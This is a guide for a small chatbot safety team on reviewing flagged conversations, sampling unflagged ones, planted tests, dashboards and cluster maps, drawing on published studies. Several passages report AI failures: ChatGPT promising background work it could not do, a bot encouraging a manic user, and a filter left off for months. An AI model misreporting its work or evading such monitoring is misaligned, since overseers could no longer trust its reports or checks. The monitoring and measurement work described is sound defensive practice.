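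The example team could keep the benefits of both by having the reviewer decide before the screen shows the AI's verdict. If the two differ, the case goes to a colleague who has seen neither verdict. If they differed on 15% of cases, these second readings would take about three and a half hours a week. The software should send the cases automatically, because in the X-ray study, participants who judged first were less likely to ask for a second opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

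If the screen shows alarms at once and holds back only reassurance, reviewers will soon learn that no alarm means "probably harmless". The X-ray tool marked findings when its confidence reached 60%. Radiologists who saw the marks before judging reported 48% of the findings just above that threshold and 20% of those just below it. Those who judged first reported 40% and 25%. Possible danger to life should still trigger an immediate alert, because delay would do more harm than the bias, but the reviewer who responds needs to read the conversation as if the alert could be wrong.

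AI suggestions can be limited to cases where they are likely to help the reviewer. In a large experiment, Noti and Chen (2022, *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*) found that people made better decisions when advice was limited in this way than when it always appeared.

### Dividing the cases

Some of the best results come from giving people and AI different cases. Jain and colleagues accepted the model's answer whenever its confidence was above 0.62 and gave the other 15% of sentences to people. On those difficult sentences, the majority vote of unaided workers was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the model. This split raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, compared with 87.7% for the model alone and 80.6% for people alone. Overall accuracy reached 91.3% when workers had quotations to help them, though some of those workers had taken part before. The researchers chose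 the 0.62 threshold using the same sentences they tested it on, which tends to inflate the measured accuracy.

People can also write the rules for when to trust a model. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022) tested this approach with 240 online workers. Each worker searched a set of comments and chose at least ten keywords. The system then reported a comment as toxic only if it contained one of the keywords and the model also classified it as toxic. A comparison group wrote rules that reported every comment containing a keyword.

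The workers' rules made the model more precise on both Wikipedia comments, which it was trained on, and Reddit comments, which it wasn't. The rules and model together also beat keywords alone on Wikipedia, but not on Reddit, where the model made too many mistakes. When the researchers tried a version of the model in a live Reddit community, the moderators asked them to switch it off because of false alarms. A chatbot team should expect similar trouble from a model developed on another service's conversations. The team might start with a narrow rule, such as accepting the label "fiction" only when the conversation names a book the school teaches and contains no remark about the pupil's own safety.

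The strongest evidence from real work is a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Swedish breast screening, reported by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other group, AI assigned each scan to one or two radiologists and helped them detect cancers. Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, and both groups had the same rate of false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but this difference could be due to chance. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* reports that radiologists had 44% less reading to do with AI.

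These radiologists could have followed bad suggestions, as those in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues did. They probably did better partly because the AI was mainly used to set how much human attention each scan received, and a radiologist still read every scan. The trial also used a real AI product, while the experiment used planted errors. Because the trial tested the whole arrangement, it can't show how much each part contributed. Sorting also makes cancer more common in the high-risk group, which can shift readers' standards, a risk described in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*.

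The example team could copy the arrangement by having two people read the 76 highest-scoring cases each week and one person read the other 200. The second readings would take a little over six hours.

### Hiding the suggestion on a tenth of cases

A team can run a simple experiment to find out whether AI suggestions help its own reviewers, which none of these studies can show. The software hides the AI's suggestion on a random tenth of cases, chosen before anyone opens them, and the reviewer decides as usual. The hidden suggestion still sets the case's place in the queue, so nobody in danger waits longer.

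In the running example, this gives about 330 cases without a suggestion over 12 weeks. The team then draws 330 cases at random from those where the reviewer saw a suggestion. For each of the 660 cases, the two reviewers who didn't handle it agree on the correct answer without seeing the AI's verdict or their colleague's decision. This takes about nine of the team's 37 free hours a week.

The team should separate the cases where the AI was right from those where it was wrong, as Jain and colleagues did. Suppose the AI was right on 280 cases in each group, and the correct decisions came out like this:

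| | AI right (280 cases) | AI wrong (50 cases) | All 330 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion hidden | 241 (86%) | 40 (80%) | 281 (85%) |
| Suggestion shown | 263 (94%) | 25 (50%) | 288 (87%) |

The middle column shows that the suggestions did serious harm when the AI was wrong. Reviewers who saw them were right 30 percentage points less often, with a margin of error of about 18 points. A manager who looked only at the last column would miss this and conclude that the suggestions help slightly or make no difference, because the gap there is two points, with a margin of about five.

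The suggestions prevented 22 mistakes and caused 15, but whether they helped overall depends on the types of mistake. The team weighs one missed serious case as heavily as 20 false alarms. If the 22 were unnecessary escalations and only two of the 15 were missed serious cases, the suggestions did more harm than good. In that case, the team could replace the AI's verdict with quoted turns from the conversation and run the test again. It should also repeat the test after changing the model and when reviewers have gained experience.

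The test can detect a large problem but not a small one, because after four weeks each group would have only about 17 cases where the AI was wrong, giving a margin of error of about 30 percentage points. It also covers only cases that reach a reviewer, not the 1,802 that the second-stage check dismisses each week.

### When the model should decide alone

If a model is better than the reviewers, asking them to approve its verdicts may only add mistakes. The 2024 meta-analysis supports this, since people and AI together did clearly worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people. Language models have also improved a great deal since most of those experiments. A team that keeps a person in the process only for appearances pays for the reading time and may get worse decisions.

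The example team already lets its second-stage check dismiss 87% of flags without a person reading them. Letting the model decide suits decisions that are frequent, easy to reverse and do little harm if wrong, and for which the team can collect enough agreed answers to measure errors. Examples include dismissing pasted spam, merging duplicate complaints and labelling wrong opening times. Showing a user the number of a crisis line also qualifies, because a mistaken offer does little harm. Pinterest's model can pass an item but not reject one, and staff check a sample of the passes.

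Phoning a parent, contacting the police and permanently banning someone aren't suitable decisions to leave to the model. Neither is dismissing a case that may involve danger to life, partly because a small team can't show that the model is good enough. To be 95% confident that the model misses fewer than 1% of the cases that do involve danger to life, the team would need to test it on about 300 of them and find no misses. At 16 flagged cases a week, collecting that many would take 19 weeks even if every flag were correct. For mania, at four a week, it would take almost a year and a half, and by then the team would probably be using a different model.

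This team's reviewers spend only 80 minutes a week on the 16 most urgent cases, so saving time is also a weak reason to hand more decisions to the AI.

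## Sampling the conversations that were not flagged

Even if the three reviewers in the example read all 2,078 flagged conversations without a mistake, they would learn nothing about what the detector misses. They would find the same 80 serious conversations if the other 97,922 contained 2,000 serious ones instead of 20, but the detector's recall would be 4% instead of 80%. To tell these cases apart, somebody has to read conversations that the detector did not flag.

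User reports catch only some of the violations that flagging misses. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views going to content that breaks its rules. This share correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, partly because people don't report content they were looking for. Similarly, someone who uses a chatbot to write scam messages has no reason to report the conversation.

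### Measuring, searching and retraining

A team might sample unflagged conversations to measure how common a problem is, to find problems nobody has thought of, or to improve the detector, and it needs a separate sample for each purpose.

To estimate how many serious conversations were missed, the team has to sample the unflagged ones at random and know each one's chance of being chosen. Suppose reviewers instead read the 300 unflagged conversations with the highest detector scores and find two serious ones. If they applied that rate to the whole unflagged log, they would report about 650 missed conversations a week when the true number is 20.

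Reviewers searching for unknown problems can follow any lead, such as a complaint, an odd phrase or a very long chat at three in the morning. A random sample is a slow way to search because most of it is ordinary use, but conversations found through leads can't show how common a problem is. OpenAI makes this distinction in its 2025 figures on distress, where it warns that new models' error rates on conversations chosen to be difficult do not represent ordinary use.

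Retraining a detector only on its mistakes can make it much worse, even though the conversations it misclassified or scored as uncertain are often the most useful for improving it. Gao and colleagues retrained Pinterest's second-stage model on different selections of past items, then measured what share of bad items it would miss if no one read the lower-scoring half of a later month's items. The model missed 15.6% after training on randomly chosen items and 71.9% after training on its own past errors. In a six-month comparison, the best selection mixed random, uncertain and recent items, and kept the proportion of bad items close to its natural level. The model trained on that selection missed 13.3% on average, compared with 17.7% for random items.

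Pinterest records whether each label came from normal review or from a random audit, and how likely the audit was to pick that item. A small team can do this with two extra columns in a spreadsheet. Without them, the team won't be able to tell later which conversations it can use for an estimate.

### What 300 random readings can show

If the reviewers read a random sample of 300 of the 97,922 unflagged conversations, it will contain 0.06 serious conversations on average, so the chance of finding any is about 6%. At that rate, they would find one roughly every 16 weeks.

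Finding none still gives an upper limit on the rate. If a share p of conversations is serious, the chance that n random readings contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce an empty sample only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

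p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the team reads 300 conversations and finds no serious ones, the limit is 1%, or about 980 serious conversations a week. An empty sample is consistent with a detector that misses 20 serious conversations a week and with one that misses 900. To bring the limit down to the true rate of 0.02%, the team would have to read about 14,700 conversations without finding a serious one. That would take all of its reading time for more than 20 weeks, and a sample that large would probably contain about three serious conversations anyway.

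Random samples are much better at measuring common problems. If 3% of unflagged conversations contain a wrong answer, a random sample of 300 will include about nine, which gives an estimate of 3% with a margin of error of about two percentage points.

### Sampling by detector score

If the detector scores every conversation, the team can sample more heavily from the unflagged conversations with the highest scores. Each group with its own sampling rate is called a stratum.

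Suppose the 2,000 highest-scoring unflagged conversations contain 15 of the 20 serious ones. If the team reads 300 of them at random, each of the 15 has a 15% chance of being selected. The chance of missing all 15 is about 0.85¹⁵, or 9%, so the team has about a 91% chance of finding at least one. When the team spread the same 25 hours of reading over the whole log, it had a 6% chance.

The team then has to correct for having read some groups more heavily than others. The Horvitz-Thompson estimate does this by dividing each find by its chance of selection:

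estimated total = Σ yᵢ / πᵢ

The sum runs over the conversations that reviewers read. For each one, yᵢ is 1 if it is serious and 0 if it isn't, and πᵢ is its chance of selection. A serious conversation found among the 300 had a 0.15 chance of selection, so it stands for 6.7 serious conversations in the stratum. The estimate is right on average, even if the detector's scores are poor, as long as every conversation had some chance of selection. If the team never reads below the top 2,000, it won't count the other five serious conversations.

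Neyman allocation is the standard rule for dividing a fixed number of readings among strata to make the estimate as precise as possible:

readings in a stratum ∝ N × √(p(1 − p))

Here N is the number of conversations in the stratum and p is the share that is serious. The team won't know p in advance, so it has to start with a guess and revise it. The rule gives more readings to large strata and to strata where the serious share is closer to half.

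### Dividing the 444 free readings

After the 276 queued cases, the team has time for 444 more readings a week. It could spend 290 of them on random samples from three strata. One of these should be the 1,802 flags that the second-stage check dismisses, four of which are serious. The table compares the split that Neyman allocation recommends with one that suits a small team better:

| Stratum | Conversations | Serious | Neyman allocation | Proposed split |
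|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring unflagged | 2,000 | 15 | 53 | 150 |
| Other unflagged | 95,922 | 5 | 211 | 60 |
| Flags dismissed by the second-stage check | 1,802 | 4 | 26 | 80 |

Neyman allocation puts most of the readings in the large stratum because a small error in its rate has a big effect on the estimated total. But 211 readings a week in that stratum would find a serious conversation only about once in 90 weeks. The proposed split estimates the total less precisely but finds about 1.3 serious conversations a week instead of 0.5. It is probably the better choice for a team that can help the people it finds and learn why the detector missed them.

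The team could use the remaining 154 readings for 40 conversations in which the user's mood worsened, 76 second readings of the highest-scoring queued cases, 36 practice cases and two follow-ups on planted tests. It will have to cut some of these in weeks when it also runs the experiment with hidden AI suggestions, which needs about 110 readings.

Here is what 12 weeks of random samples might produce:

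| Stratum | Read | Serious found | Each find stands for | Estimate per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring unflagged | 1,800 | 14 | 13.3 | 15.6 |
| Other unflagged | 720 | 0 | 1,599 | 0 |
| Flags dismissed by the second-stage check | 960 | 2 | 22.5 | 3.8 |

The weighted estimate is about 19 missed conversations a week, close to the true figure of 24. Without the weights, the 16 found in 3,480 readings would give an estimate of about 460.

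These results are good enough to evaluate the second-stage check, which passes 76 serious conversations a week to reviewers and dismisses an estimated 3.8, a miss rate of about 5%. Because the sample turned up only two serious conversations, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 15%, but the team can rule out the possibility that the check dismisses half of the serious conversations.

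These results are much weaker evidence about the detector. By the rule of three, up to 0.42% of the conversations in the large stratum could still be serious, or 400 a week. The detector's recall is about 84% if that stratum contains no serious conversations and 16% if it contains 400. A team that reports recall to its managers should give both figures.

A single find in the large stratum would add 133 missed conversations a week to the estimate, and there is about a 4% chance of one in 12 weeks. A reviewer's mistake would have the same effect, and a reviewer who wrongly called one in 700 harmless conversations serious would make about one such mistake in 720 readings. Two people should confirm every find in this stratum. A real find is valuable for what it shows about the detector, but the team shouldn't announce 133 missed conversations a week based on that one conversation.

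### How a large platform measures prevalence

Pinterest uses the same weighting on a far larger scale. According to Dobi and colleagues, it has drawn daily random samples for more than a year. An item's chance of selection depends on a weight:

weight = views × (risk score + ε)

The small constant ε gives even the lowest-scoring items some chance of selection. Pinterest counts views to learn what people saw. A chatbot team would leave views out so that each conversation counts once.

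Using risk scores made bad items 6 to 11 times more common in the samples than sampling by views alone. But giving the scores too much influence can make estimates less precise. In a simulation, the confidence interval became 46% narrower when the sampling weights included the score, and slightly narrower again when they used its square. With the fourth power, it was almost three times as wide as with the plain score, because a few low-scoring items counted very heavily in the estimate. With less accurate scores, the estimates stayed correct on average but became less precise.

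Dobi and colleagues describe a company that uses a language model to label between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day for each of three policy areas. The company introduces a measure only after comparing the model's labels with the majority vote of three people. It can typically detect weekly changes of 5 to 6.5%. A small chatbot team can copy the sampling and weighting, but by reading a few hundred conversations a week it can't expect anything like this precision for rare harms.

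Using a model to label the sample creates another source of error. If r is the model's recall and f is the share of harmless items it wrongly marks, then:

measured rate = r × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

If the true rate is 0.1%, and the model catches 90% of real cases (r) and wrongly labels 0.1% of the other items (f), the measured rate will be 0.19%, nearly double the true one. For rare problems, false alarms distort the result much more than misses do. Pinterest therefore doesn't trust a sudden rise until the model has labelled the same items again and experts have read those that affected the estimate most.

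The team can solve the formula for the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

This correction works well only if the team has good estimates of r and f. Pinterest uses it when f reaches about a tenth of the measured rate.

### Combining a model's labels with human readings

Prediction-powered inference corrects a model's labels without separate estimates of r and f. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start with the model's labels on a large sample, then use a small sample with human labels to measure how far off the model is:

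estimate = average of f over N conversations − average of (f − Y) over n conversations

In this formula, f is the model's label and Y is the reviewer's, each 1 for a problem and 0 otherwise. N is the large sample and n is the small one. The 95% confidence interval is:

estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of (f − Y) / n + variance of f / N)

Survey statisticians have long used the same calculation under the name of the difference estimator.

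For the example team, suppose reviewers have read 600 randomly chosen conversations from the large stratum over ten weeks, looking for bad answers. A language model labels the same 600:

| | Reviewer: bad answer | Reviewer: no bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model: bad answer | 24 | 12 |
| Model: no bad answer | 6 | 558 |

The model marked 6% of these conversations and the reviewers marked 5%, so the model's rate is one percentage point too high. The team then runs the model on another 20,000 random conversations from the same stratum and weeks, and it marks 6.4%. Subtracting that point gives a corrected estimate of 5.4%, give or take 1.4 points. The 600 readings alone would give 5.0%, give or take 1.7 points. Reviewers would need to read about 900 conversations to get the narrower interval without the model.

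The method requires both samples to come from the same population, so the team can't use queued cases as the human sample. The reviewed conversations must also be new to the model. If the team used them to write the model's prompt, the model will look more accurate than it is. The interval relies on a normal approximation, which requires a reasonable number of disagreements between model and reviewer.

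That last condition usually fails for rare harms. If the model and the reviewers agreed on all 600 conversations, the formula would estimate the variance of the model's errors as zero, and the interval would look almost exact. By the rule of three, the model could still be wrong on up to 0.5% of conversations, or 480 a week in this stratum.

The correction can also make an estimate less precise. The plain version helps with a rare problem only if the model makes fewer mistakes than there are real cases. Serious conversations make up 0.02% of the unflagged log, or one in 5,000, so a model that was wrong about one conversation in 1,000 would make the interval about twice as wide as one based on human readings alone.

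*PPI++* (2023) introduced a version that gives less weight to a poor model, and claimed that its intervals always improve on those from human labels alone. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) proved that this claim is false for small samples, because the same few human labels must also be used to estimate how much weight to give the model. For normally distributed data, the model's labels help only if their correlation with the human labels exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.13 for 60 readings and 0.04 for 600. The model in the example has a correlation of about 0.7, well above both thresholds. But in one of the paper's tests with 20 labels, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 87% of the time.

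Letting a model choose what people read is riskier still when the problem is rare. *Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 142,404 card payments, of which 223 were fraudulent. With about 3,560 labels, the intervals from three model-guided methods contained the true rate between 63 and 82% of the time, compared with 92% for random sampling and for ordinary prediction-powered inference. The researchers suspect that the model's confident mistakes were part of the cause, since it had given 39 of the frauds a probability below 1%. A sample that misses such cases makes the estimate too low and its interval too narrow. The five serious conversations in the example's large stratum are confident mistakes of this kind, so the team should keep its 60 random readings there even though they nearly always find nothing.

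### Starting from worsening moods

All of these estimates require the team to know what it is counting. OpenAI looked for failures it hadn't anticipated by starting from changes in users' moods. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how AI judges search past ChatGPT conversations for places where the user becomes more upset, frustrated or discouraged. The judges then assess whether something the chatbot did might have caused the change. The search covers only conversations from people whose settings allow it.

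Conversations with a worsening mood were roughly twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave. In one, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete selected data, and ChatGPT wrote code that deleted entire rows. The request was ambiguous, and the mistake became obvious only when the user ran the code and complained. In another, ChatGPT kept promising to work in the background and gave delivery times, then admitted after several hours that it couldn't do the work.

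The judges also reproduced known differences between models without being told what to look for. For example, they found that GPT-5 was less colloquial than GPT-4o and made fewer untrue statements. In a separate test against experts' labels, newer judges detected problems more accurately than older ones. That test had a higher share of problem conversations than normal use does, so it doesn't show how many false alarms the judges would raise in normal use.

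Doubling the odds is a modest gain compared with the running example, where a conversation from the high-scoring stratum is 37 times as likely to be serious as an average unflagged one. If a tenth of all conversations showed a worsening mood and were twice as likely as the rest to contain a failure, that tenth would contain only 18% of the failures. The method also misses people who are happy with a bad answer, such as someone in a manic state whom the bot encourages.

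One of Sheahan's examples, found almost by accident, was a user asking ChatGPT to polish a message begging someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The judge mistakenly attributed the distress in the message to the user. A small team should expect and value such accidental finds, since the purpose is to discover new kinds of failure. It might choose ten of the 40 conversations it reads this way each week by another sign, such as unusually long sessions at night. When the team finds a new type of failure, it can add a question about that failure to the random sample to measure how common it is.

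### Planted test conversations

A sample can show that the detector missed a conversation, but not whether a flag raised on a Sunday night would reach anyone. A team can check this by sending an artificial conversation through the live system. These planted tests cover every step from the chatbot's reply to the phone alert, whereas known-answer cases go straight into the queue and test only the reviewers.

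Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit, used planted tests to check whether ChatGPT alerts parents when a teenager is in danger. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes the work, which the nonprofit published in October. Testers created more than a dozen accounts with teenage ages and linked each to a parent's account. They played four characters, such as a 14-year-old who asks for a plan to end her life and a 13-year-old who asks how to cut herself more deeply. The testers disclosed the danger explicitly within the first few exchanges, and the conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour. No parent account received an alert.

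The institute also ran a broader set of mental health prompts on two other linked accounts, one before and one after OpenAI launched its teen version in August:

| Test | Prompts | Prompts that called for crisis resources | Alerts to parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the launch | 990 | 541 | 2, after three hours and three days |
| After the launch | 450 | 251 | 2, within an hour |

Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports a post-launch test. The result isn't a detection rate, because the prompts covered many conditions the alerts were never meant to cover, and a parent doesn't need a separate alert for each message.

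OpenAI's main objection concerns the new accounts. It told the Associated Press that most of the testing might have finished before the parental controls became active (*Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised*, ABC News, 2026). Linking can take several hours while OpenAI checks the parent's identity. Once that is done, OpenAI says it aims to send alerts within an hour. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI also pointed to its own larger-scale data, which showed ChatGPT displaying more hotline information to under-18s. That data is relevant to a separate criticism, about missed crisis referrals, but doesn't show whether parents receive alerts.

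The institute learned of the roughly three-hour delay only when OpenAI reviewed a draft. It then found that some accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. The institute's director said in NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) that several of the accounts linked for longer still produced no alerts.

OpenAI's objection weakens the result but doesn't invalidate it. Suppose five of the accounts had been linked for long enough. If the system alerted parents in half of such conversations, the chance of five failures in a row would be about 3%. The institute hasn't said how many accounts had been linked for long enough, so readers can't do this calculation with the real number.

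The institute's explanation, that alerts depend on an account's history of sensitive conversations, is less certain. The accounts that produced alerts had weeks of such history, but they had also been linked for weeks, so a linking delay would produce much the same pattern. Only the new accounts linked for more than three hours can help distinguish between the two explanations. Common Sense Media had already found in November 2025 that alerts took at least 24 hours, according to Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*.

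A team that tests its own chatbot can avoid most of this dispute because it can see inside the system. It should first send a message that is certain to raise an alert, to prove that the account and the phone number work. Then it can send the real test and record the time at each stage:

| Stage | What to record for the bicycle conversation |
|---|---|
| Chatbot | Whether it noticed the possible goodbye and offered help |
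| Detector | Whether it flagged the conversation, and at which turn |
| Second-stage check | Whether it kept the flag |
| Queue | Whether the case went to the top and triggered a phone alert |
| Reviewer | Whether someone opened it within 30 minutes and escalated it |

Tests should arrive at night and at weekends as well as during working hours. Some should come from new accounts and others from accounts with months of ordinary homework questions. The writers should base the tests on conversations the detector has missed, because a test full of obvious keywords is too easy for it to catch.

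Two tests a week would give 104 a year. If all of them reached a reviewer in time, the rule of three would put the failure rate for conversations of that kind below about 3%. After only 20 successes, the rate could still be as high as 14%.

Reviewers should know that the team uses planted tests, but not when. One named person needs a list of the test accounts, and reviewers must be able to reach that person before anyone phones a parent or the police. The team should leave the tests out of its counts, since two extra cases a week would noticeably raise the figure for possible danger to life, normally 16. Some tests should be harmless lookalikes, such as the *Macbeth* conversation, because a system that raised an alarm about everything would pass every test that depicted an emergency.

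## The overview screen for the team

A small team needs a shared dashboard that shows whether something has changed, whether the detectors are working and whether the reviewers are keeping up. Someone starting a shift should be able to read it in a few minutes and know whether to do anything.

### Seven displays and the decisions they support

The example team could start with these displays. The values describe an ordinary week, and some are invented:

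| Display | Ordinary week | Decision it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed problems per 1,000 conversations | 0.76 (range 0.60 to 0.95) | Whether to look for a cause |
| Precision of each detector | 3.8% overall | Whether to adjust or retire a detector |
| Age of the oldest unread severe case | 10 minutes | Whether to call a second person |
| Reading hours per reviewer | 7.7 for the queue | Whether to move cases or cut other reading |
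| Estimated missed conversations | 19 a week | Whether to change the detector or the second-stage check |
| New or growing clusters of conversations | Two | What to read next, and whether to build a new detector |
| Coverage and last successful test of each detector | 100%, this morning | Whether to call an engineer |

Some of these figures are easy to calculate wrongly. To calculate the detector's precision, the team has to include its sample of dismissed flags. If it counted only the flags that the second-stage check keeps, it would get 28% instead of 3.8%. Figures based on few flags are also imprecise. If reviewers confirmed 4 of a keyword rule's last 50 flags, its precision could be anywhere from about 2% to 19%, so a fall to 2 in 50 the next month is weak evidence that the rule has become less precise.

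The age of the oldest unread case is more useful than the average wait. Suppose reviewers open 15 of the week's 16 most urgent cases within ten minutes, but the last has been waiting for ten hours. The median wait is still no more than ten minutes, while the oldest-case display shows ten hours against a limit of 30 minutes.

The screen should show the estimated number of missed conversations with its range, because the true number could be in the hundreds. It should show reading load in hours, because a possible goodbye message takes longer to review than a complaint about opening times.

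There is little evidence that any particular set of displays works, so the case for these seven rests on arithmetic and published failures rather than trials. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and practitioner sources. Of the 78 that presented a method or tool, 45 had no formal evaluation, 24 reported offline or controlled tests, and only nine reported tests in a live service. For generative AI, most of the evidence came from practitioners' writing and vendors' claims. Software did much of the observing, but people still did much of the work of setting up monitors, investigating problems and responding, so each display needs a named person who will act on it.

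### Why the number of flags misleads

The number of flags is the easiest figure to put on a dashboard, but it says little about risk. The table shows what would happen to the example's weekly count after three different changes:

| What changes | Flags | Serious conversations per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2,078 | 1 |
| Traffic doubles | 4,156 | 1 |
| The detector flags 3% of harmless conversations instead of 2% | 3,077 | 1 |
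| Serious conversations double | 2,156 | 2 |

A manager watching this count would worry about the second and third rows and probably miss the fourth. Because nearly all flags are false alarms, the number of flags rises by less than 4% when serious conversations double, which is within ordinary weekly variation.

Confirmed cases would double from 76 to 152 in the same week. Dividing them by the number of conversations removes the effect of traffic, but not the effect of thresholds. With the three thresholds compared earlier for the second-stage check, reviewers would see 68, 76 or 79 serious cases from the same conversations. The team should draw a vertical line on the chart at every change of threshold, model or policy. If it can, it should run the old and new settings side by side for two weeks to learn how much of a jump comes from the change.

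Precision can mislead in a similar way. If serious conversations fell by half, the detector's precision would drop from 3.8% to 2.0% even though it worked as before.

### A control chart for confirmed cases

A control chart shows whether this week's number differs from the usual one by more than chance would explain. It has a line for the average and two limits, and the team investigates when a point falls outside them.

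Counts of separate, unrelated events often follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the average. The standard deviation is then the square root of the average, and the usual limits are three standard deviations either side. For 76 confirmed cases a week, assuming that reviewers recognise every serious case they open:

76 ± 3 × √76 = 76 ± 26

The limits are therefore about 50 and 102. If nothing changes, chance alone will push a week outside them about once in eight years. When traffic varies, the expected count varies with it, so each week needs its own limits. With n conversations and an average rate of λ per conversation, they are:

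nλ ± 3 × √(nλ)

Here are four possible weeks:

| Week | Conversations | Confirmed cases | Limits | Investigate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100,000 | 81 | 50 to 102 | No |
| Exams | 130,000 | 104 | 69 to 129 | No |
| School holiday | 60,000 | 46 | 25 to 66 | No |
| Ordinary | 100,000 | 46 | 50 to 102 | Yes |

The holiday week and the last week have the same count, but only the last week's is unusual. Before treating the fall as good news, the team should check whether a detector has stopped, whether someone has changed a threshold and whether reviewers have finished the queue. It should also count cases by the date of the conversation, because counting by the date of the decision produces a false dip during a backlog and a false peak afterwards.

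The Poisson assumption fails when cases arrive in groups. One fraud ring may open 30 accounts, a trick for getting around the bot's restrictions may spread through a school in a day, and a death in the news may lead many users to write about suicide. If every case came in a group of four, the standard deviation would double and the correct limits would be about 24 and 128. A team that kept the narrower limits would get a false signal in about 13% of weeks, or seven times a year, and would soon start ignoring the chart.

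A simple check is to divide the variance of past weekly counts by their average, which should give a ratio near 1. Over 12 weeks, chance alone would push the ratio above 1.8 only about 5% of the time. If it is higher, the team can count each incident once or set the limits from the variation it has seen. School terms and other regular cycles need their own averages.

The chart is also poor at detecting moderate changes. Suppose a fifth of the example's conversations come through a phone app, and the detector stops running there. Confirmed cases fall from 76 to about 61 a week, well inside the limits. The chance that at least one of the next eight weeks falls below the lower limit of 50 is only about 44%. A common extra rule, to investigate after eight weeks in a row on the same side of the average, would raise the chance of detection by then to about three-quarters, but two months is still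 a long time to leave a fifth of conversations unmonitored.

Rare problems need a different chart, such as one showing the time since the last confirmed case. With an average of four mania cases a week, the lower limit on a weekly chart is below zero, so even a week with no cases can't fall below it. At that average, the probability of one empty week is about 2%, and of two in a row about 0.03%, so two empty weeks in a row are a reason to test the detector.

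### Maps of conversations

All the displays so far count problems that someone has already defined. A cluster map groups conversations by subject and can show a new use of the chatbot before anyone has named it. The best-known design is Clio ("Claude insights and observations"), which Anthropic used to study a million conversations with Claude without having people read them (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024).

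Clio starts by extracting "facets" from each conversation. Software counts some of them directly, such as the number of turns, while a language model writes others, such as a short description of the task. An embedding model then turns each description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers. The k-means algorithm groups conversations whose numbers are close together.

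A language model reads samples from each cluster and writes a title and summary. Because there may be thousands of clusters, Clio arranges them in a hierarchy. An analyst can open a broad heading such as writing assistance and find narrower ones below it. Finally, Clio shows the clusters on a map that the analyst can colour by size, growth, language or safety classifier scores.

Clio protects privacy at several stages. The model leaves out private details when it describes a conversation and again when it summarises a cluster. Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts, and a model then reads the remaining summaries and removes those that still contain private information. Tamkin and colleagues also count details about a small group, such as a business with 15 people, as private. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, they found no private data in the finished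 clusters.

The Clio paper reports an accuracy test on 19,476 artificial chats whose subjects were already known. Clio put 94% of them under the right broad heading, compared with 5% for random guessing. This shows that Clio can recover the main subjects of a large collection, but it is much weaker evidence that it can find something rare. Artificial chats may also be tidier than real ones. The bicycle conversation would probably end up in a cluster about writing short notes. If it formed its own cluster, the privacy threshold would remove it. The same threshold can hide one account that produces thousands of fake reviews, and in a small school it might remove much of the map.

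A cluster map is better suited to finding patterns across many accounts. Anthropic used Clio to find a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, and then banned them. It also looked for unexpected uses after launches and around major world events.

Clio also helped Anthropic find harmless subjects that its classifiers flagged too often and harmful ones that they flagged too rarely. A small team can do this by comparing each cluster's subject with its number of flags. In the running example, about 2% of conversations get a flag. Suppose a cluster of 400 conversations about rewriting scenes from plays has 60 flags instead of the expected eight. The reviewers could read ten of the 60 and, if all are like the *Macbeth* case, adjust the detector. If a cluster about messages asking strangers for gift cards had no flags, that would suggest the detector is missing harmful conversations.

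The cost should be manageable for a small team. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a run of 100,000 conversations costs $48.81. That is one week's traffic in the example, so weekly runs would cost about $2,500 a year at 2024 prices.

K-means can split or merge groups differently each time it runs, and the model may give an old group a new title. A dashboard that listed every unfamiliar title as a new cluster would therefore show something new every week, whether or not the conversations had changed. It is safer to keep last month's clusters, sort this week's conversations into them, and show which clusters have grown fastest and which conversations fit none of them well.

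Later methods look at accounts, as in the summaries by Sumers and colleagues, or at the chatbot's own failures, as in OpenAI's search for worsening moods. A cluster map shows neither well, but the team can use it with the least prior idea of what might be wrong.

### A classifier that was off for eleven months

A dashboard can show few flags because there is little to flag or because a detector is off. The clearest published example is in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), released on 14 August. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes the incident in detail.

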